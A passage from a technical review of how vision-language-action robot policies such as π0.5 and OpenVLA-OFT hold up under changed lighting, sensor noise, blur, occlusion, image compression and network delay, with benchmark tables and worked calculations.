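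Morgan and colleagues kept this test in Colosseum V2, along with changes to the colour and texture of the table and background. They measured small average losses for π0.5, but the averages also cover recoloured objects, added objects and a moved camera, so they do not isolate the effect of light or background.

The contrast with the older benchmark is consistent with their suggestion that a large, pretrained visual encoder helps. π0.5's encoder has about 400 million parameters, and ACT's has about 11 million. But π0.5 seldom succeeded even on clean input, and the two policies differ in many ways besides their encoders.

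### Reasons for a small drop

A policy that loses only five or ten points may not have learned to recognise objects under different lighting. Fei and colleagues split their layout test in two, adding irrelevant objects in one half and moving the target object in the other. π0, π0-FAST, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA lost little when objects were added and much more when the target moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies have partly memorised where the target usually is. Such a policy would also do well with a new tablecloth, because the target is still in its usual place.

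Memorised positions cannot fully explain the policies' success, because it falls to almost zero when every camera is blacked out. The policies need some visual information, but perhaps less than they would need to locate an object where they have not learned to expect it.

A second possibility is that the change was too mild to matter. A new wall texture may not alter any part of the image that the policy uses, and turning shadows off may even make the scene easier to interpret. The strongest brightness setting in LIBERO-MOR is also modest compared with real variation in lighting, since sunlight through a window can be more than a hundred times as bright as a table lamp at night. Automatic exposure would compensate for much of that difference, but not evenly across a scene that is half in the sun.

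Fei and colleagues think policies lose little performance under changed lighting largely because the wrist camera's close-up view is more stable. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 85.8% of attempts under changed lighting with a wrist camera and 68.2% without one. The wrist camera makes almost no difference when the background changes (92.4% with it and 92.5% without).

But the wrist camera explains only a small part of OpenVLA's collapse. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT_w both use one third-person camera, yet under changed light OpenVLA succeeds in 4.4% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT_w in 68.2%. OpenVLA-OFT_w started from OpenVLA's weights, so most of the improvement must come from its retraining, which changed the action head and introduced action chunks, among other things. OpenVLA-OFT_w's clean success rate is also 19 points higher.

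The wrist camera's effect also varies by task suite. Adding it nearly doubles success on LIBERO-Long, from 46.0% to 89.4%, but lowers success on LIBERO-Object by 12 points. The version without the camera is a separately trained network, so this comparison cannot measure how much OpenVLA-OFT itself relies on its wrist view.

The tests with two perturbations at once offer another way to judge a small drop. In these runs, Fei and colleagues measured 82.1% success for OpenVLA-OFT under changed light alone, a loss of about 15% from its clean rate of 97.1%. When something else in the scene had already changed, the same light changes cost more:

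| Already changed | Success without light change (%) | Success with light change (%) | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 82.1 | 15 |
| Object layout | 71.75 | 57.2 | 20 |
| Background | 85.75 | 67.1 | 22 |
| Robot's starting pose | 39.1 | 29.65 | 24 |
| Blur, fog or distortion | 71.5 | 54.0 | 24 |
| Camera viewpoint | 57.3 | 39.65 | 31 |

All five results deviate from independent effects in the same direction, but only those for camera viewpoint and for blur, fog or distortion do so significantly. OpenVLA-OFT's tolerance of new lighting seems to depend partly on the rest of the scene being familiar. That matters for a robot that moves to another room, where the lamps, walls and camera position are all likely to change.

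### Real lamps and tabletops

On a real robot, changing the background reduced success far more than simulated results suggest. Fei and colleagues had a robot pick up cookies and tested six kinds of perturbation at three levels. Success fell from 66.7% in the original scene to 60%, 20% and 0% as the background changes became stronger, averaging 26.7% across the three levels. Moving the camera produced the same average. In simulation, moving the camera lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 37.4 points, while a new background lowered it by only 4.7.

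The sample was probably very small. Fei and colleagues do not give the number of attempts, but the success rate at every level is a multiple of 20%, which would fit five attempts per level. If so, there were 10 successes in 15 original attempts and 4 in 15 with changed backgrounds. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The result suggests that simulated backgrounds may be too easy, but it is weak evidence for the size of the effect. The experiment did not test changes in lighting.

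Morgan and colleagues changed the colours of the light and the background in the real-robot tests they used to check their simulator. However, those tests used ACT, so they don't directly measure how a change in lighting affects a VLA policy.

By a standard calculation, a hardware experiment would need about 95 attempts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like OpenVLA-OFT's in simulation, from 97.1% to 85.8%. Neither hardware experiment varied daylight or camera exposure. A test of exposure could run every lamp setting twice, once with the exposure locked and once with it on automatic, to separate the effect of the light from the camera's response to it.

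## Sensor noise, blur and blocked views

Noise, blur and dirt damage the image itself, whereas a clean, sharp image of a badly lit table still records what is there. Noise and blur distort every pixel but leave traces of the whole scene, while a blocked view hides part of it completely. In tests, every policy fails more often as more of the image is blocked, but some policies fail badly under blur that others tolerate.

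### Formulas and physical causes

Let x be the clean image and x′ the image that the policy receives.

**Additive noise** follows

x′ = x + n,

where n is a random error drawn separately for each pixel, often from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The camera then limits the result to the range from 0 to 255. The errors come from heat in the sensor, from its electronics and from light itself, which arrives as separate photons. A pixel that collects N photons on average varies by about √N between exposures, which is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. In a dark room, the camera amplifies this variation along with the weak signal, so the image looks grainy. Dead pixels are a related fault: they always read 0 or 255, whatever is in front of the camera.

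The encoder can average out some of this noise. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels contains 196 independent errors, so its average brightness varies by only σ/14. This is 5 grey levels when σ = 70, which is more than a quarter of the full range. Noise obscures thin edges more because they cover only a few pixels. Clipping also lowers contrast because a black pixel can only become brighter. At σ = 70, a black bowl has an average value of 28 instead of 0.

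**Blur** is a convolution,

x′ = x ∗ k,

which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The kernel k is the small grid of weights, which add up to 1. Poor focus gives a round kernel, and sideways motion during the exposure gives a line. A wrist camera that focuses well on the table from 40 centimetres may blur a mug 5 centimetres away.

**Occlusion**, or a blocked view, replaces pixels:

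x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · c.

The colour of whatever is in the way is c, and the mask m is 1 for covered pixels, 0 for clear ones, and in between for pixels behind a drop of water. Where m is 1, nothing of x remains, so restoration software can only estimate the missing part from its surroundings.

### Smear from a moving wrist camera

If a camera with a focal length of f pixels moves sideways by d during the exposure, an object at distance Z smears across f · d / Z pixels.

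Suppose a wrist camera with a focal length of 300 pixels moves at 0.25 metres per second, 20 centimetres from an object, with an exposure of 20 milliseconds. The camera travels 5 millimetres during the exposure, so the smear is 300 × 0.005 / 0.2 = 7.5 pixels. That is about half the width of a 14-pixel patch, so roughly half of the edges at right angles to the motion are smeared across two patches.

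At 10 centimetres from the object, the smear doubles unless the arm slows down. A shorter exposure reduces the smear but collects less light, which makes noise worse. A third-person camera with the same focal length, one metre away, smears the moving gripper by only 1.5 pixels and keeps the table sharp. If the wrist camera moves straight towards the object, the smear runs outwards from the centre of the image, and a point 100 pixels from the centre smears by 2.5 pixels.

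These figures assume the focal length applies to the image the policy receives. If it applies to a 640-pixel-wide image that software then shrinks to 224 pixels wide, the smear falls from 7.5 pixels to 2.6.

Motion blur also makes the object's apparent position slightly out of date. The middle of the smear shows where the object was halfway through the exposure, 2.5 millimetres from its position at the end. An error this small would seldom ruin a grasp by itself, and the unfamiliar look of a smeared object is a more likely cause of failure.

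### Noise, blur and blocked areas in LIBERO-MOR

The table shows success rates for five of the seven policies that Chen and colleagues tested. Each cell lists the rates at the mild, medium and strong settings, in that order.

| Perturbation and settings | π0.5 (%) | GR00T N1.7 (%) | TBD-VLA (%) | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | UniVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 97 | 95 | 95.5 | 92.5 | 79 |
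| Noise, σ of 2.6, 7.7, 12.8 grey levels | 74 / 71.5 / 70 | 66 / 66 / 63.5 | 65.5 / 66.5 / 66 | 64.5 / 57.5 / 56 | 57 / 51 / 35 |
| Motion blur, 5, 9, 15 pixels | 65 / 34.5 / 0.5 | 63 / 63.5 / 53 | 65.5 / 66.5 / 64.5 | 56 / 26.5 / 2 | 4 / 0.5 / 1 |
| Defocus, σ of 0.5, 1.7, 4 pixels | 72.5 / 27 / 0 | 67 / 64 / 47 | 69 / 69.5 / 55.5 | 68 / 37 / 1.5 | 52.5 / 2 / 1 |
| Splash, 5, 17, 36% covered | 70.5 / 66 / 53.5 | 58.5 / 55 / 55 | 63.5 / 56 / 49.5 | 52 / 38.5 / 26 | 39 / 20 / 9.5 |
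| Blocked area, 10, 20, 40% covered | 62 / 45 / 21.5 | 57 / 41.5 / 20.5 | 52 / 42 / 19 | 41.5 / 17.5 / 7.5 | 28 / 18 / 8 |
| Camera shake, up to 0.7°, 2.8°, 8.4° | 72 / 63 / 23.5 | 66 / 64 / 31.5 | 67 / 70.5 / 42 | 66.5 / 59.5 / 25 | 56 / 53 / 27.5 |

Blocking part of the image does more damage on average than any of the other 21 perturbations. The seven policies' mean relative robustness under blocking is 32.7%, with a range of 22.8% to 44.2%. Under motion blur the mean is 45.9%, but the range is far wider, from 2.3% for UniVLA to 68.6% for TBD-VLA. Under defocus, relative robustness ranges from 23.4% to 67.7%.

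This benchmark shows an unexplained drop even at its mildest settings, so the change from mild to strong is again the better guide. By that measure, noise does little harm at these strengths, and only UniVLA's loss of 22 points clearly exceeds sampling error.

The policies differ much more under blur. As motion blur increases from mild to strong, π0.5's relative robustness falls from 67.0% to 35.6% and then to 0.5%. TBD-VLA stays near 68% throughout, about the same as under the faintest noise, so the blur itself probably has almost no effect on TBD-VLA.

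TBD-VLA can complete these tasks with a 15-pixel smear, which suggests that the blurred images still contain enough information and that π0.5 fails mainly because of how it processes unfamiliar images. TBD-VLA might instead be relying mostly on memorised object positions, but it does use its images to some extent, since its success falls from 52% to 19% as the blocked area grows.

The results for motion blur and defocus are consistent when both are measured by how far they spread light. If the motion filter weights its pixels equally, its three lengths spread light with standard deviations of 1.4, 2.6 and 4.3 pixels along one direction. UniVLA succeeds in about half its attempts at a spread of 0.5 pixels and almost never at 1.4 or more. π0.5 succeeds in 65% of attempts at 1.4 pixels, roughly 30% around 2 pixels and almost none at 4. Defocus tends to reduce success more than motion blur of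 similar spread, presumably because it removes detail in both directions.

Simulated splashes of water, milk, coffee and juice are less harmful than blocked areas of similar size. π0.5 succeeds in 53.5% of attempts with 36% of the image splashed, compared with 21.5% when a mask covers 40%, possibly because some of the scene remains visible through the liquid. The difference is much smaller for UniVLA, which succeeds in 9.5% of attempts with splashes and 8% with the mask.

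The camera shake test moves the simulated camera by small random amounts but keeps the images sharp, whereas a real shaking camera would also blur them. With a focal length of 300 pixels, a turn of 8.4° shifts the image by about 44 pixels. TBD-VLA hardly reacts to motion blur but drops from 67% to 42% between the mild and strong shake settings, so its tolerance of blurred edges does not protect it when objects appear in the wrong place.

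### Different strengths, different rankings

The "noise" column in LIBERO-Plus, which contains blur, fog and distortion but no random pixel noise, shows equally large differences between policies. Fei and colleagues measured these success rates before filtering the tasks:

| Policy | Clean (%) | Noise column (%) | Relative robustness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 75.8 | 89 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.4 | 84 |
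| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 76.7 | 79 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_m | 97.6 | 76.3 | 78 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 73.8 | 76 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w (no wrist camera) | 95.3 | 51.4 | 54 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 25.3 | 27 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 19.3 | 25 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 17.6 | 20 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 12.2 | 15 |

OpenVLA-OFT's 76.7% in LIBERO-Plus is surprisingly high, since the policy succeeds in only 1.5% of attempts in LIBERO-MOR with blur of σ = 4 pixels, and the LIBERO-Plus defocus filter ranges from σ = 1 to σ = 10 pixels. The 76.7% is an average over all five kinds of filter, so good results with fog and mild distortion could offset failures with strong blur. Alternatively, the LIBERO-Plus filters may not be applied to the wrist camera. Fei and colleagues say only that the filters distort the "input images".

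Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, found noise far more harmful than blur, the opposite of LIBERO-MOR's result. Their noise has σ = 70, more than five times LIBERO-MOR's strongest setting. It reduced π0's success rate from 96.0% to 51.4% and left OpenVLA's at 0.8%. Their "motion blur" is a mild round blur with σ = 1 pixel, and π0 still succeeded in 93.7% of attempts under it.

That blur result also makes the large losses at LIBERO-MOR's mild settings look more suspicious. π0 lost 2.3 points at σ = 1, whereas π0.5 lost 24.5 points in LIBERO-MOR with half that blur. The policies differ, but slight blur alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

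Guo and colleagues also simulated dead pixels by setting a tenth of the pixels to extreme values. This reduced π0's success to 20.8%, much lower than under their random noise, but OpenVLA did better with dead pixels (21.6%) than with random noise (0.8%). On a mid-grey image, the dead pixels cause a root-mean-square change of about 40 grey levels, compared with 70 for the noise, so the total amount of distortion does not predict which fault is worse for a given policy. Scattered black and white dots could disturb π0's encoder in a way that smoother noise does not, though Guo and colleagues did not examine the encoder's features.

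For blocked views, the disagreement is even larger. Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, tested OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 with several kinds of noise and masks. Subtracting the improvements from their extra training gives these success rates for the original policies:

| Perturbation | OpenVLA (%) | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | π0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 70.25 | 96.5 | 89.75 |
| Gaussian noise | 65.5 | 93.5 | 91.75 |
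| Salt-and-pepper noise (black and white dots) | 47.5 | 95.25 | 88.25 |
| Random occlusion | 35.75 | 94.5 | 87.25 |
| Structured occlusion | 55.5 | 93.5 | 91.0 |
| Random erasing | 37.5 | 94.5 | 86.75 |
| Patch of local noise | 50.25 | 92.5 | 90.0 |

Random occlusion halves OpenVLA's success rate but lowers OpenVLA-OFT's by only two points. In LIBERO-MOR, masks that cover 10% of the image reduce OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 41.5%. The masks in the two tests presumably differ in size, the cameras they cover or how long they stay in place. A mask that jumps between frames leaves each part of the table visible at some replans, while a fixed mask can hide a mug for the whole attempt.

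Another test by Fei and colleagues suggests that it matters which camera is blocked. When they replaced the third-person image with a black frame and kept the wrist view, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 do much worse in LIBERO-MOR with 40% of the image covered. LIBERO-MOR's masks may also cover the wrist view, which would explain the difference. Alternatively, a partial image may mislead a policy more than a black one, because the policy may mistake the edges of the mask for objects.

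Tests on real robots have so far added artificial noise to real camera images. Xie and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on an AIRBOT Play arm. With changing noise, it placed a cube on a plate in four of ten trials, down from eight, and a carrot in a bowl in eight of ten, down from ten. If the noise had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one between eight and four would still arise by chance about 17% of the time.

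Guo and colleagues used a Fairino FR5 arm with a room camera and a wrist camera, and described how attempts fail under noise and blur. Noise can hide an object's outline, so the robot doesn't identify it. In a task that puts bread on a plate, blur can hide where the two touch, and the robot tries to grasp the bread again after putting it down. In that case the policy has located the bread but estimates wrongly how far the task has progressed.

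### Dirt on the lens and obstacles in the scene

A dirty lens and a box in front of a mug can produce the same image at one moment, but the images differ once the camera moves.

Suppose the box is 40 centimetres from a wrist camera and the mug is behind it, 60 centimetres away. If the camera moves sideways by 12 centimetres, the box shifts by 300 × 0.12 / 0.4 = 90 pixels in the image and the mug by 60. The 30-pixel difference may be enough to bring the mug into view from behind the box. For two objects at distances Z₁ and Z₂, the relative shift is

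f · b · (1/Z₁ − 1/Z₂),

where b is the sideways movement. An obstacle right beside the mug hardly shifts relative to it, so the camera has to move much further or look from above.

Dirt on the lens covers the same pixels in every frame. Moving the camera may bring an object into a clean part of the image, but the dirt then hides something else. In a wrist camera's image, the fingertips stay in nearly the same place, so a smear there hides the moment of contact wherever the arm moves. On a fixed third-person camera, dirt hides the same part of the table until someone cleans the lens.

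A policy can look past an obstacle only if it makes the necessary movement. The normal reach towards the mug may be enough. If the mug stays hidden, the policy must have learned to search for it, which it would not learn from recordings in which the operator could always see the target. Xie and colleagues note that the arm can also block the third-person camera, as can clutter and dirty lenses. But the arm blocks that view in the training recordings too, so this kind of occlusion is more familiar to the policy.

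LIBERO-MOR applies its masks and splashes as filters on the finished image. If they stay in place, they represent something stuck to the lens, which a policy cannot see around by moving the camera. The results therefore do not measure how well these policies handle a box on the table blocking the view. Testing that would require placing the box in the simulated scene.

Hard-edged masks are also a poor model of dust. A lens gathers the light for each pixel through its whole opening, so a speck half a millimetre wide in front of a 1.5-millimetre opening blocks at most a ninth of the light to any pixel. It casts a faint, soft shadow. Grease spreads light across the image and lowers contrast, somewhat like fog. Opaque masks better represent tape, thick mud or a loose cable.

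### Possible reasons for the differences between policies

The design of the visual encoder alone can't explain the gap between OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, which score 76.7% and 25.3% in the LIBERO-Plus noise column. Both use an encoder that combines two pretrained networks, SigLIP and DINOv2. Even OpenVLA-OFT_w, which has no wrist camera, scores twice as high as UniVLA. Training may have changed the two encoders differently, so encoder differences could still explain why one policy tolerates blur and another does not. None of the four studies swapped one encoder for another while keeping the rest of the policy the same.

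Image resizing is another untested candidate. Each policy in LIBERO-MOR prepares images in its own way. Halving an image's width by averaging pixels also halves the width of any blur and roughly halves the noise, so the same filter can give two policies different amounts of blur. Chen and colleagues could check this by applying the filter after each policy resizes its images.

In a more direct test of the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the LIBERO-Plus noise tests was 25 percentage points higher with the camera than without it. As with lighting, though, the two versions were trained separately.

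The type of action head does not explain the results for blur. Under the strongest motion blur, π0.5 succeeds in 0.5% of attempts and GR00T N1.7 in 53%, although both use flow matching. Guo and colleagues compared π0 with π0-FAST, which has the same underlying vision-language model but predicts action tokens. They found that π0 held up better as image noise increased, and they credit its action head. In LIBERO-Plus, however, π0-FAST lost fewer points than π0 under blur and fog. Any advantage of one action head over the other may therefore depend on the kind of degradation.

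With 20% of the image covered, AVA-VLA succeeded in 20.5% of attempts, compared with 45% for π0.5. AVA-VLA uses information from earlier in the task, which could help when something temporarily blocks the view. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from memory.

The best-tested explanation is exposure to degraded images in training. When Guo and colleagues trained π0 against perturbed inputs and actions, its success under their strong noise rose from 51.4% to 93.8%. Training only against perturbed actions raised it to just 55.7%, so the perturbed inputs account for most of the gain. When Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT_m on perturbed recordings, its noise score on the filtered benchmark rose from 78.6% to 89.3%. More training without such images did not help. RIPT-VLA, which adds reinforcement learning, had a noise score 2.9 points lower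 than OpenVLA-OFT's on the unfiltered benchmark.

These experiments show that training can produce large differences in robustness without a new encoder. They do not establish that training caused the difference between TBD-VLA and π0.5. Chen and colleagues tested ready-made versions of both policies and left controlled comparisons of architecture and training to future work.

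## Compressed, delayed and dropped frames

Many VLA policies are too large for a robot's onboard computer, so operators run them on a server and send the camera images over a network. Even a sharp, well-lit image can then lose detail, arrive late, or never reach the policy.

### From the camera to the policy

Software on the robot encodes each image, often as a JPEG, which only approximates the fine detail within small blocks of pixels. The encoded image waits in a queue until the link is free, then crosses the network in packets. A decoder on the server turns it back into pixels, the policy predicts an action chunk, and the server sends the commands back to the robot.

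Strong compression removes detail from an image. A slow encoder, a long queue or a distant server delays the image, so it is out of date when it arrives. If the network drops the image, the system usually reuses the last one it received.

When an image is missing, the policy replans from an older one. If the network drops each image with probability p, independently of the others, the image in use is on average p/(1 − p) replan intervals older than it would be without drops. At p = 30%, the average is 0.43 intervals, and 70% of the time the image is no older at all, whereas a fixed network delay makes every image older.

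### How a slow link makes images late

Suppose a robot sends a 95-kilobit image every 333 milliseconds. A 1-megabit-per-second link takes 95 milliseconds to send each image and is idle most of the time. At 250 kilobits per second, each image takes 381 milliseconds, so each one waits 48 milliseconds longer than the one before. After ten seconds, a new image is 1.8 seconds old when it arrives, and the delay keeps growing.

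These sizes come from Hyeonjun Kim, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Image Compression for Vision-Language-Action Models*. They calculated that JPEG images at quality 95, the default in the robot software ROS 2, would take 134 milliseconds to reach a server at 1 megabit per second and 446 milliseconds at 500 kilobits per second. The slower transfer misses their 333-millisecond deadline.

Their figures match a textbook formula for queues with randomly timed arrivals, s / (1 − s/T), where s is the time to send one image and T is the average interval between images. At 500 kilobits per second, s is only 191 milliseconds, and the rest of the delay is time spent waiting in the queue. A single camera sending equal-sized images at regular intervals would have no queue at that speed and would meet the deadline. Random arrivals are a better model of many cameras sharing a link.

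One remedy for a growing delay is to discard waiting images whenever a newer one is ready, which drops frames instead. Kim and colleagues did not test this, but their results with dropped frames suggest it would help.

### π0.5 on simulated bad links

Kim and colleagues developed SPARC, a neural network that compresses images for robot policies. They compared it with JPEG using the policy π0.5 on 24 simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365. They sent the images over links with limited bandwidth, a fixed round-trip delay, a varying delay, or dropped frames.

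| Link | JPEG success (%) | SPARC success (%) | JPEG relative robustness (%) | SPARC relative robustness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 38.7 | 57.2 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% of frames dropped | 40.6 | 55.4 | 105 | 97 |
| 30% of frames dropped | 37.6 | 52.3 | 97 | 91 |
| 250 ms delay | 30.2 | 49.0 | 78 | 86 |
| 250 ± 50 ms delay | 25.3 | 44.4 | 65 | 78 |
| 500 ms delay | 18.7 | 39.9 | 48 | 70 |
| 500 ± 100 ms delay | 13.3 | 32.8 | 34 | 57 |
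| 500 kbps | 6.1 | 49.0 | 16 | 86 |
| 300 kbps | 2.2 | 49.8 | 6 | 87 |
| 100 kbps | 2.0 | 50.7 | 5 | 89 |
| 50 kbps | 1.7 | 49.9 | 4 | 87 |

With JPEG compression, dropping 30% of the frames changes the success rate by less than the margin of error, which is about three points for 50 attempts on each of 24 tasks. A half-second delay halves the success rate.

A varying delay does more harm than a fixed delay with the same nominal value. The simulated link delivers images in the order they were sent, so one late image can hold up those behind it, which probably raises the average delay.

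Slow links hurt JPEG most. A JPEG image here is about 71 kilobits, so a link of 500 kilobits per second needs 0.14 seconds to send one. Success fell below the rate measured with a half-second delay, which 0.14 seconds alone could not cause, so the images were probably queuing. A SPARC image is about 3.5 kilobits, so even the slowest link sends one in 0.07 seconds. SPARC still loses seven or eight points on all four slow links, with no trend between 500 and 50 kilobits per second. Kim and colleagues do not explain that loss, and queuing would not produce such a flat result.

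SPARC takes about 106 milliseconds to encode an image on the laptop beside the robot and about 18 milliseconds to decode it on the server, while JPEG takes half a millisecond in total. Kim and colleagues calculate that JPEG is faster for a single camera on links above roughly 1 megabit per second.

### Why the two codecs differ on a clear link

SPARC's 57.2% on a clear link is also well above the roughly 41% that π0.5 achieves with uncompressed images. Compression cannot add information about the scene, so the gain must come from how SPARC processes that information.

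Kim and colleagues trained SPARC's 156-million-parameter decoder to reduce the error in π0.5's actions, using the same demonstrations that had trained the policy. The decoder can therefore learn to redraw images in a form that π0.5 handles better, which amounts to extra training for the whole system. When they left the decoder untrained and adapted only the encoder, success fell to 0%.

They suspect that SPARC also helps by removing distracting background. SPARC uses most of its data for the gripper and the target object. When they covered the 30% of each uncompressed image that SPARC ranks as most important, success fell from 41% to 2%. But covering the least important 30% also lowered it, to 34%. If the background were mainly a distraction, hiding it should have helped, unless the masks themselves interfered with the policy.

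The two columns of success rates therefore reflect more than the difference in image compression. By relative robustness, SPARC still performs better under delay, while JPEG performs slightly better with dropped frames.

### Less detail without delay

A policy can succeed with little image data if the images arrive on time. In *Kinematic Hypothesis Context*, Lu (2026) ran OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO with compressed video from two cameras. The policy received a new pair of images at every replan, 2.5 times a second, with no added network delay. At 9.5 kilobits per second, less than 2 kilobits per image, it succeeded in 88.5% of attempts, compared with 96.0% with uncompressed images.

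This is consistent with the failure of JPEG at 500 kilobits per second. Lu's video codec is a neural network that encodes mainly what has changed since the previous image, so it needs far less data than JPEG.

Below 9.5 kilobits per second, the codec has to skip images, and the policy sees the last one again. At 6 kilobits per second, it skips 47% of them, and success falls to 22.8%. Lu then separated the effect of old images from that of lost detail by having the server redraw the arm in the last image. The server can calculate the arm's current position from the joint angles that the robot also sends. With one version of the codec, success was 30.4% when the policy saw the last image unchanged and 43.1% when the server redrew the arm, at nearly the same data rate. At 10.7 kilobits per second, where the codec skips fewer than a tenth of the images, redrawing made no difference.

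Robots also succeeded more often with coarser images than with fewer images in two other comparisons. At 8.3 kilobits per second, sending images at half the width and height gave 62.6% success, while sending full-size images half as often gave 50.0%. Lu also retrained the codec to produce coarser images. At 6 kilobits per second, this reduced the share of images it skipped from 45% to 19%, and success rose from 43.6% to 72.6%.

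### Delay and lost commands in LIBERO-MOR

Chen and colleagues tested JPEG compression in LIBERO-MOR, along with two faults in the commands sent from the policy to the motors. "Action delay" makes each command take effect one, three or five time steps late. "Action dropout" replaces 5%, 10% or 20% of the commands with zeros, so the arm receives no movement command for those steps. Neither fault alters the images, but a delayed command resembles one computed from an old image.

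| Policy | JPEG quality 90 / 50 / 20 (%) | Delay of 1 / 3 / 5 steps (%) | 5 / 10 / 20% of commands lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 74.5 / 68 / 59.5 | 72.5 / 63.5 / 35 | 73.5 / 76.5 / 72.5 |
| TBD-VLA | 64.5 / 67.5 / 65 | 65 / 55 / 42.5 | 70 / 69 / 66 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 70 / 62 / 63 | 59 / 44 / 14.5 | 64.5 / 70 / 64 |
| UniVLA | 50.5 / 24 / 5 | 51 / 34 / 15.5 | 54 / 56 / 49.5 |

Relative robustness averages 47.7% under delay and 70.2% under dropout across all seven policies and three severities. The benchmark's unexplained drop at mild settings affects all of these scores, so the change from left to right within a cell is a better guide than the scores themselves. These four policies score only slightly lower when they lose a fifth of the commands than when they lose a twentieth. With a delay of five steps, a quarter of a second at LIBERO's 20 steps per second, all four score between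 22 and 45 points lower than with a delay of one step.

At the strongest settings, compression also harms π0.5, TBD-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT much less than delay does. UniVLA is the exception, as it is with noise and blur.

### Why an old image misleads a policy

Even without a network, a robot executes most of an action chunk some time after the camera took the image. Training prepares the policy for this delay because the tenth command in a chunk is what the operator did ten steps after the image. But the policy is not trained for images that arrive late, so it treats an image that is already ten steps old as current, and the robot begins with a command it should have executed ten steps earlier.

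The policy may also correct the same error twice. Suppose the gripper is 1 centimetre to the left of a mug, and at each replan the policy moves it by the full error shown in the image. With current images, one correction puts the gripper in place. If every image is one replan old, the image still shows the original error after the first correction, and the policy moves the gripper another centimetre to the right. The error, in centimetres with left as negative, cycles through −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. Joint readings could show that the arm has already moved, but only if they are newer than the image and the policy uses them.

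The system can avoid some of this if it knows how old each image is. It can discard the first ten commands of the chunk and start with the eleventh, provided the chunk is long enough. The robot then executes the commands planned for the current moment, although they cannot account for anything that happened after the image was captured.

*RTPolicy* (Hou, Ni et al., 2026) uses time stamps in this way on a two-armed robot. The policy predicts 1.5 seconds of motion at a time. The system aligns each new chunk with the moment its images were taken, then blends it into the motion already under way. The policy takes no instruction and learns a single task, so it is not a VLA policy.

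Hou and colleagues varied how often the policy received new images while the robot stacked two blocks and covered them with a cup. The robot succeeded in 94% of attempts with ten updates a second, 88% with five and 70% with two. With 50 attempts at each rate, the first two results are too close to tell apart, but the drop to 70% is unlikely to be due to chance. A policy doing a task that needs precise placement therefore still needs frequent new images, even when its timing is good.

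### Where the order reverses

The evidence suggests that a persistent delay of a quarter to half a second harms most of these policies more than moderate compression or an occasional dropped frame. However, the studies use different tasks and policies, and there is no common scale for comparing JPEG compression with delay. Compression or dropped frames can also do more harm than delay.

UniVLA is the clearest case of compression doing more harm than delay. It succeeds in 5% of attempts with JPEG quality 20 and in 15.5% with a five-step delay. For a policy this sensitive to fine detail, sending less compressed images with a short delay may work better.

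Every policy also needs a minimum level of image detail. SPARC's success with π0.5 falls from 57.2% to 14.4% when the data per image shrinks to just over a quarter of what it was. On a real arm, one of its failures with strongly compressed images was stacking a cup on the wrong one. In Lu's tests at about 10.7 kilobits per second, the link can carry nearly every full-size image, and halving the width and height lowers success to 71.0%. Sending every image at full size gave 90.9% but exceeded the data rate limit by 8%.

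Lost frames do much more harm with video compression than with JPEG, because a video codec usually sends changes from the previous image, while each JPEG image is complete. After a loss, Lu's receiver keeps showing the last image until a complete new one arrives, so the policy may replan several times from an old image after a single lost packet. Losing 10% of packets at 8.3 kilobits per second lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success from 72.4% to 46.4% with the redrawn arm and from 55.8% to 22.9% without it. The same loss rate did no measurable harm to π0.5 with JPEG.

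Delay matters least while nothing is moving. A fixed camera's image of a still table is as useful after two seconds as when it was captured, so a robot that waits for a detailed image before it starts to reach loses only time.

### Policies designed for delay

*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides the policy between the server and the robot. Its system, CloudEdgeVLA (CE-VLA), runs OpenVLA-OFT's large network on the server and sends the network's internal features to the robot instead of finished commands. On the robot, a small visual encoder processes the current image, and a small action head combines the result with the latest features from the server, so the robot never waits for the server.

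In training, Peng and colleagues give the server network two images from the same demonstration, a current one and one from a random number of steps earlier. The action head has to predict the same correct action in both cases, with the current image available through the small encoder. The loss is

L = (1 − λ) · L_fresh + λ · L_stale,

where each term is the average absolute error of the predicted actions, and λ rises from zero during the first part of training. Features that describe the gripper's exact position in the old image are of little use for this, while features that identify the task and the target remain useful. The policy does not need to know how old the features are.

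CE-VLA was compared with ordinary policies and with VLASH, which keeps the policy in one piece but moves the robot's joint state forward to when the commands will take effect. VLASH's policy therefore receives the arm's future position but an old image. The table gives average success over the four LIBERO suites, with delays drawn at random up to the stated limit.

| Policy | No delay (%) | Up to 10 steps (%) | Up to 20 steps (%) | Up to 40 steps (%) |
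|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 72.3 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.9 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| UniVLA | 95.1 | 36.4 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| VLASH | 96.8 | 56.3 | 12.7 | 1.7 |
| CE-VLA | 96.0 | 91.0 | 87.7 | 73.5 |

At LIBERO's usual rate, 40 steps is two seconds, twice the longest delay in CE-VLA's training.

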